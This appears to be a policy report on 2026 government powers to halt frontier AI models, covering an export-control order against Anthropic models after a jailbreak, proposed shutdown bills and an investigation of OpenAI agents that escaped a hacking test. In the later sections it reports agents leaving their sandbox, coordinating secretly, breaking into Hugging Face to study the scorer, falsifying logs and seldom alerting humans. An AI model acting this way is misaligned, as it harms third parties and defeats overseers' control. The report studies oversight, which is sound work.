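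Officials could reply that Amazon's researchers had obtained only a sample of what the model could do. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On this view, the danger is that someone will find a broader jailbreak and reach abilities that no other model has. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that defeat most of a model's safeguards at once, but thousands of hours of testing had not produced one for Fable. So the disagreement was partly about what future attacks would achieve, which retesting the known technique could not settle.

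Semafor reported another possible reason, a suspicion inside the government that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

Congress learned little more about the order. On June 18 a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the department for its legal basis and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because the department does not necessarily consult other agencies before sending such letters. The public could read the department's letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16.

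### Commercial and political motives

Amazon, which warned of the flaw, had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It stood to lose from the order, which makes its warning somewhat more credible but doesn't show that the flaw was serious. Amazon would not discuss the details and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

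The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Sacks, who had called the company "woke", denied that the June order was related to this dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Published evidence would have helped people judge which explanation was right.

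Anthropic also had a lot at stake, because it had just filed confidentially to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Some critics thought its marketing had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's argument that if a company describes its product as a munition, some government will eventually believe it.

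### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls let officials act within hours, but they were poorly suited to the case. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the model's code or parameters.

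The department's best argument is probably that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail because the export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. Mayer Brown, slightly more sympathetic to the government, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis in the public record.

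On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A state AI project would have no paying customers to bring such a case, and its staff could not freely publish a rebuttal as Anthropic did.

### How the models came back

Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). No published test defined what would count as a sufficient fix. The press reported that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with known methods. The talks were at an impasse by June 16, after several days of meetings in Washington.

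Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable. Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100 US companies and agencies. The main protection was therefore a list of approved users, which Lutnick could change at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it remained unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

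On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls. He cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. The classifier fell short of the officials' demand for a safeguard that nobody could bypass, so they had either relaxed that demand or never held to it firmly.

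In return, Anthropic made three promises, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from Lutnick's letter:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also announced it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, and provide computing power for government research.

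Much of what Anthropic agreed to has little to do with the flaw that Amazon found. Anthropic had strong reasons to agree anyway, because open hostility with the administration could have disrupted its share sale (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Whether or not Lutnick meant to do so, an official who both makes the finding and sets the terms for restarting can use a halt to obtain concessions on other matters.

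The arrangement was fast, however. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed to the two weeks it took to reach the partial release, and the whole episode lasted less than a tenth of the 255 days that a Nunn-McCurdy certification can take. But no rule set an end date or required a review, and the controls would have stayed until Lutnick chose to lift them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. The company said it did this at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do, and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The general release followed on July 9, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

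Officials issued no order in this case and published no finding. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But Axios had reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler came close to confirming this in July. When asked how the government could compel the next company to cooperate, he said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

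A request backed by that kind of threat is harder to contest than an order. Legion LegalTech had a letter it could challenge in court, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 did not. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of even asking what the policy was, for fear of export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

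### The unpublished framework

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned took shape in early August, when the White House went over it with selected companies but decided not to publish the text. People briefed on the meetings described the contents to reporters, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the most detail. The framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

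Therefore, nobody is clearly responsible for finding that a model is too dangerous to release. The NSA director decides only whether a model is covered. Since participation is voluntary, the developer can apparently release the model if the 30 days run out with the tests unfinished or the two sides still in disagreement, though it would do so knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

The framework does cover companies' internal use of a model in one respect. During the review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' use of their own unreleased models. Such use would be the central problem in a state AI project, which might never release anything.

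The White House has said little in defense of the secrecy. Although the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, the framework itself is not. An official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web, and added that the administration was consulting many companies. A better reason to keep the benchmarks secret is that developers could train their models to pass a published test. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says that a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold has real value, and is a sturdier basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. But the case for secrecy does not extend to the framework's procedures, because publishing who decides, by when and with what right of appeal would not help anyone cheat on a test or attack a computer.

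Critics of the secrecy have quite different aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome regulation, criticized a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored one of several bills that would write federal oversight of such models into law, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

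The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries mainly about favoritism, since a president with secret rules could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. In September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. The framework's text was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who may see it.

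## Who could order an AI shutdown under the bills of 2026

The June order relied on export law, which fitted the case badly. Four proposals from 2026 would give the government an express power to halt dangerous AI, and each puts someone different in charge of it:

- The homeland security secretary would decide under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.
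- The commerce secretary would decide under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Licensed private verifiers would report dangers to the secretary.
- A federal judge would decide under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.
- A new cabinet-level agency would decide under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

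Congress has passed none of these bills, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Lieu's text dates from July 13 and the FRONTIER Act's from July 22. On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced their ban as "forthcoming legislation", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement cited the attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a safety exercise. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, and Sanders was still urging a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

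Anthropic's text never became a bill. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Politico published the draft on October 16 and that the company confirmed it was circulating it. Within days Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting a different bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a real chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

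### What sets off each power

Under the Kill Switch Act, something must already have gone wrong. The homeland security secretary has to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which can mean any of four things:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
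3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The secretary could therefore make the finding quite often. Deciding how to respond would be harder, because the bill requires a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill sensibly excludes incidents during red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws) or other structured testing, since such tests are meant to provoke bad behavior.

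Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must instead find that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

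According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft uses the same figures but lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The figures match those in California's AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found thresholds of this size in every US bill it compared. Lieu's thresholds are lower, but they apply to harm that has already happened.

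The casualty figures set how bad the event must be but not how probable. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a risk of 0.5% or of 5%, and the FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". The two experts imagined earlier could both apply this test honestly and reach opposite findings. Congress would be leaving the secretary or the judge to decide how probable the disaster must be.

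The ban would apply to AI systems based on what they can do. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody would have to show that harm was near, so the most disputed part of the evidence would not be needed. But the agency would have to decide how broad a "broad range" is, and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

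### Proof, appeals and penalties

Both cabinet secretaries could halt a model before any challenge to the order is heard. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither can veto the order. The bill sets no standard of proof. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

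The order has no end date, and the bill gives no conditions for lifting it. The secretary must send Congress a report covering the incident, the finding and the action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline. A company that disobeys could pay up to $20 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act divides the halt into two stages. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before making the full finding. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but this is a limited check because the secretary may appoint the hearing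 officer and makes the final determination.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Until there is a final order, the company can challenge the halt in court only by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, a federal district judge in Washington can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the judge considers whether the secretary acted reasonably, so a judge who would have left the model running might still have to uphold the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

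Some of these rules would have made the June episode quite different. In every order, the secretary would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any fix the company could make. Once those conditions were met, the secretary would have to lift the order. This would make it harder to use a halt to win concessions on other matters. Four congressional committees would get a copy within three days, possibly with a classified annex, and the secretary would have to publish final orders with redactions.

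The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June order, because Lutnick's letter cited the diversion of technology to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could cite the same reason.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to win in court before it could halt a model, although the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have the legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. If the department won, the model could be shut off for 45 days, according to Rijo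 (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

The judge would also have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In the notation used earlier, the judge would be instructed to weigh *C*, the harm from a needless halt, but not *L*, the loss from continuing. The draft accounts for *L* only through its minimum thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A danger to 51 people and a danger to everyone both meet the first threshold, so the test doesn't instruct a judge to act on a smaller probability when far more lives are at stake.

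It is unclear how much the draft would restrain the rest of the government. The draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could bypass the judge by sending another letter like the one it sent in June.

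The ban would pause advanced AI development until the new agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency, advised by a board of AI experts, would then monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The Sanders and Casar summary doesn't mention a standard of proof, a route of appeal or reports to Congress.

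### Licensed private verifiers

A secretary or judge would need to learn what was happening inside a laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would report at least every six months. Its reviews would cover models the company uses only internally.

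The verifier judges whether the company has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is partly a value judgment. If it simply compares expected values, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits passes even with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. The test also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the loss.

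If a verifier finds that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must consider an emergency order but need not issue one, and so remains the certifier.

The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to warn. A verifier loses its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Injured people can sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so one that follows the rules faces little legal risk. But the company under review chooses the verifier, which gives the verifier a commercial reason not to warn.

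Anthropic's draft bill does less to protect evaluators' independence. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. Laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted by Hashim).

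The draft also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk, counted from the end of the evaluator's assessment. An evaluator who became alarmed halfway through could finish the assessment before the 72 hours began. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline runs from when the verifier reaches its conclusion.

### An escaped agent, from the first hour to day 60

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A large AI company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent. At hour 0 the agent breaks out of its test environment and reaches the open internet. The company says the agent is under control and could not cause mass harm. Officials think it could attack a power grid and want the company to shut it down, but the company wants to keep it running to study what happened.

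This scenario assumes that the company is big enough for every proposal to cover it and that officials hear of the escape at once. The second assumption is optimistic, because the Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act gives it 72 hours, or 24 hours to tell the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Time | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
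|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The homeland security secretary can order a shutdown | The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order | The company decides while Commerce prepares its petition |
| 48 hours | The secretary decides; the company's time to request reconsideration is running out | The secretary decides; no court can yet review the evidence | The judge decides if Commerce has filed; otherwise the company |
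| One week | The secretary decides; an answer to any request for reconsideration is due about now | The secretary decides; the company has three more days to request a hearing | The judge decides, if Commerce has filed |
| 60 days | The appeals court decides if the company has petitioned; otherwise the order stands | The order has lapsed, or it is final and a judge may be reviewing it | A 45-day order from the first two weeks has run out, unless a court has extended it |

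Under the Kill Switch Act, the escape itself is probably a loss-of-control scenario, so the homeland security secretary would not have to settle the argument about mass harm. The company's best defense would be that everything happened during structured testing. The secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. If a court sided with the company, the secretary would have had no emergency power over the escape, however dangerous the agent was.

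Mass harm is the central question under the FRONTIER Act, but the commerce secretary needs only a preliminary view of it to order a halt in the first hour. A mistaken halt could last 45 days before a final order. If the company waited until day 10 to request a hearing and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 40. The secretary would then have five days to issue a final order, which could keep the agent off until day 135 without renewal.

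Under Anthropic's draft, the agent keeps running until the department convinces a judge that it is dangerous, so doubt about the danger favors the company. Hashim credits the draft with useful provisions on containment failures and company security. But an agent that could copy itself onto rented servers would have time to do so before the department could file in court.

The ban would probably have made the test illegal during the initial pause. Later, the new agency would presumably be in charge at all four points, because its duties include supervising the removal of capabilities such as unauthorized hacking.

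### Whether the bills would bind a government project

If the agent instead belonged to an AI project that the government ran itself, none of the four proposals would clearly bind that project.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to ruling out a shutdown order against a federal project. Its duties apply to an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which hardly describes a national laboratory working in secret. More importantly, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". As long as the project was lawful, the commerce secretary could not make the finding the bill requires, even if they believed the project was about to lose control of a model.

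It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would cover a private contractor's classified work. The bill covers companies that also sell AI commercially, and it lets a developer delay its public report on a confidential national security deployment if it sends the report to the Commerce Department. But a contractor could argue that its classified work is an activity of the federal government and therefore exempt. If that argument failed, an order from the commerce secretary would be the only way to restrict the contractor on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The energy secretary might then be unable to suspend the work on that ground, even if the Department of Energy was paying for it.

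The Kill Switch Act covers only entities that offer an AI system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a government laboratory building a model for its own use. The homeland security secretary can update this definition by rule and must consider the need to cover work that could advance AI in national security. But no rule could remove the bill's exemption for entities whose system is only for "personal, academic, or non-commercial" use. The bill would already cover a contractor with a large commercial AI business, and because it does not exempt classified work, it arguably reaches a classified model that such a company operates.

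Anthropic's proposals are less clear. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train sufficiently large models and spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their revenue, so a state project could qualify. But the leaked draft would require the Commerce Department to go to court, where it would be suing another part of the same government. The Justice Department normally represents both sides in such a dispute, and federal courts are reluctant to hear such cases.

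The ban has the broadest language, since "no person or entity" could develop superintelligence. The sponsors' summary doesn't include the definitions needed to tell whether a federal agency is an "entity". The corporate death penalty would be meaningless for a government department.

Congress could fix the definitions with a sentence or two. Finding a suitable certifier would be harder, because a cabinet secretary judging a state project would work for the same president as the people running it.

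### Secretary, judge or verifier

A cabinet secretary can act within an hour and can see intelligence that a company or judge may not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that an AI shutdown must take effect before anyone contests it, because some mistakes are permanent. In this view, the government already has this power in practice, as the June order showed, so a formal procedure that lets companies quickly challenge a shutdown order would be an improvement.

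The objection is that a secretary is a political appointee who may have other reasons to act. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that had been targeted by a "capricious executive branch" and now wanted protection. With a state project, the secretary would instead have strong political reasons not to order a halt. The bills' appeals are for companies that want to lift a halt, so nobody outside the government could appeal against a refusal to order one.

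Federal judges serve for life, so a president cannot dismiss one for an unwelcome finding. *Trump v. Slaughter* left the members of an AGI board with little protection from dismissal, which makes a court the obvious alternative. Judges also normally explain their decisions. Cimino, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the power to halt a model "substantial" and wanted courts to guard against its abuse.

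Courts can act faster than critics of the draft suggest. Cimino compares the proposal to workplace safety law, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that under that law a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer. Mowshowitz replies that loss of control, unlike a workplace accident, is not an ordinary danger. It is also easier to judge whether a trench may collapse than whether an AI model is hiding its goals. A judge with no technical staff would depend on experts from the two sides, one of which built the model.

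A court also cannot start a case by itself. If only the Commerce Department may file, no judge will hear a case against a state project that the president wants to continue. Congress could let a verifier file the petition instead, though the courts might question whether a private firm has the right to sue over a danger to everyone.

Verifiers would know far more about the technology than a judge or secretary, and they would already be inside the laboratory when something went wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluator would probably be the government's only observer there. The usual objection is that the laboratory hires the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules make a serious attempt to address this, but they require independence from the AI industry, and in a state project the government would both hire the verifier and license it.

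## Outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026

A verifier inside a laboratory is useful only if it can work out what an AI system did and why. The best evidence on this comes from the incident that Sanders and Casar cited for their ban. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

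### From the first warning to the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and each other.

Staff noticed problems well before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI discovered that they had also taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the service, which wiped the message board. It resumed testing on July 7, and the agents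 had a new board the next day.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week later. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on July 19 led staff to discover the agents' role, and they began stopping the tests. On July 25 OpenAI halted all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the hacking.

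On June 27, the on-call staff in effect found that the danger did not justify a halt, without knowing all the relevant facts. Even on July 5, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI had already halted the model when it brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. The two organizations agreed to terms on July 29. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms in detail.

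OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could request more records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

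OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response to OpenAI's comments. They mention no right for OpenAI to delay publication, but it reviewed drafts four times between August 2 and August 24, and both sides published on August 26. Much of that time went into analyzing new data, which greatly improved the report.

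OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR had recently proposed that investigators of such incidents ask what motives drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how agents later took over part of OpenAI's own network.

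A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could cut text and decide whether to invite METR again. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

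At the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete they were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI's larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied a much broader set, the same kind of check traced 99 of 100 messages to a likely author. Any certifier could use this method to estimate how much it has not seen, if it has one nearly complete record to sample from.

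### The agents' actions and motives

About 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them sent an alert.

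The investigators concluded that the agents "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test was scored. The agents had found a way to produce the flags within hours. But they believed that a second check of their records would disqualify them for cheating, and they hoped to find clues about that check at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never included one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

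The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their numbers. A text search found 1,196 transcripts that referred to the board, a count that anyone with the data could confirm. To study motive, the investigators used an AI model to classify the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

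The investigators did not have time to read every transcript by hand, since many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. In one case it played down an act that the investigators considered plainly deceptive, and they could not rule out that it had misled them elsewhere. The transcripts themselves were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them, apparently as small experiments.

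OpenAI gave a somewhat different account of the motive. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called cheating by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but it also described agents that already had their flags and kept attacking because of the check they imagined. The two accounts are compatible, but the difference in emphasis could affect what a trigger covers. Stealing answers is ordinary cheating, so a trigger based on deception might cover only agents that study a check in order to fool it, which is closer to deceiving an overseer.

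### Loss of control, persistence or a bad test

Nobody disputes that the agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company, or that OpenAI didn't want them to. But if a rule required a state AI project to stop when it lost control of a model, the project's certifier could accept all of these facts and still be unsure whether the rule applied.

The main doubt is whether OpenAI could reliably stop its agents. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept the agents off the message board for only about a day after testing resumed, and Hugging Face finally locked them out. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. This is a good reason to count the incident as loss of control, because people cannot stop something they have not noticed. However, OpenAI began stopping the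 tests within about a day of the July 19 alert and had shut down the research model's family, apart from one overlooked version, by July 23.

OpenAI itself described "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributed much of it to persistence. It had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and the longer agents worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. If persistence was the problem, the remedy is better training and stronger safeguards, which might not require a long halt. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, although it also called the incident a "warning shot".

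Others mainly blame the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Similarly, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, the model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. If the test was to blame, the project could fix the test and continue.

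But real work also includes impossible tasks, and nobody labels them in advance. A model that breaks into another company when it gets stuck would be dangerous outside a test too. OpenAI also found that, before the July attack, probing of off-limits systems and serious unauthorized communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

All three explanations may be partly right. To weigh them, a certifier would want to know what the same agents would do if their tasks were solvable, or if they could cause greater harm. Rerunning the research model on a repaired test would help answer this, but the investigators had no access to the model, and their terms excluded the question of greater harm.

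A trigger could avoid the argument about causes by naming an act, such as unauthorized use of another organization's accounts. That trigger would have stopped the project in May, two months before the attack. But the first such act OpenAI reports was minor. An agent looking for a missing file tried a Hugging Face credential that someone had left exposed online. A government would be under pressure to ignore such a sensitive trigger, even after accepting it.

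### Models that suspect they are being tested

Testing the model again would also be less informative if it recognized that it was being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI's report, says that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

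The 96% figure does not measure how often the model was convinced it was in a test, how often it behaved better because of its suspicion, or how often it suspects a test during real work. If it suspects a test almost as often during real work, it might behave equally well in both settings.

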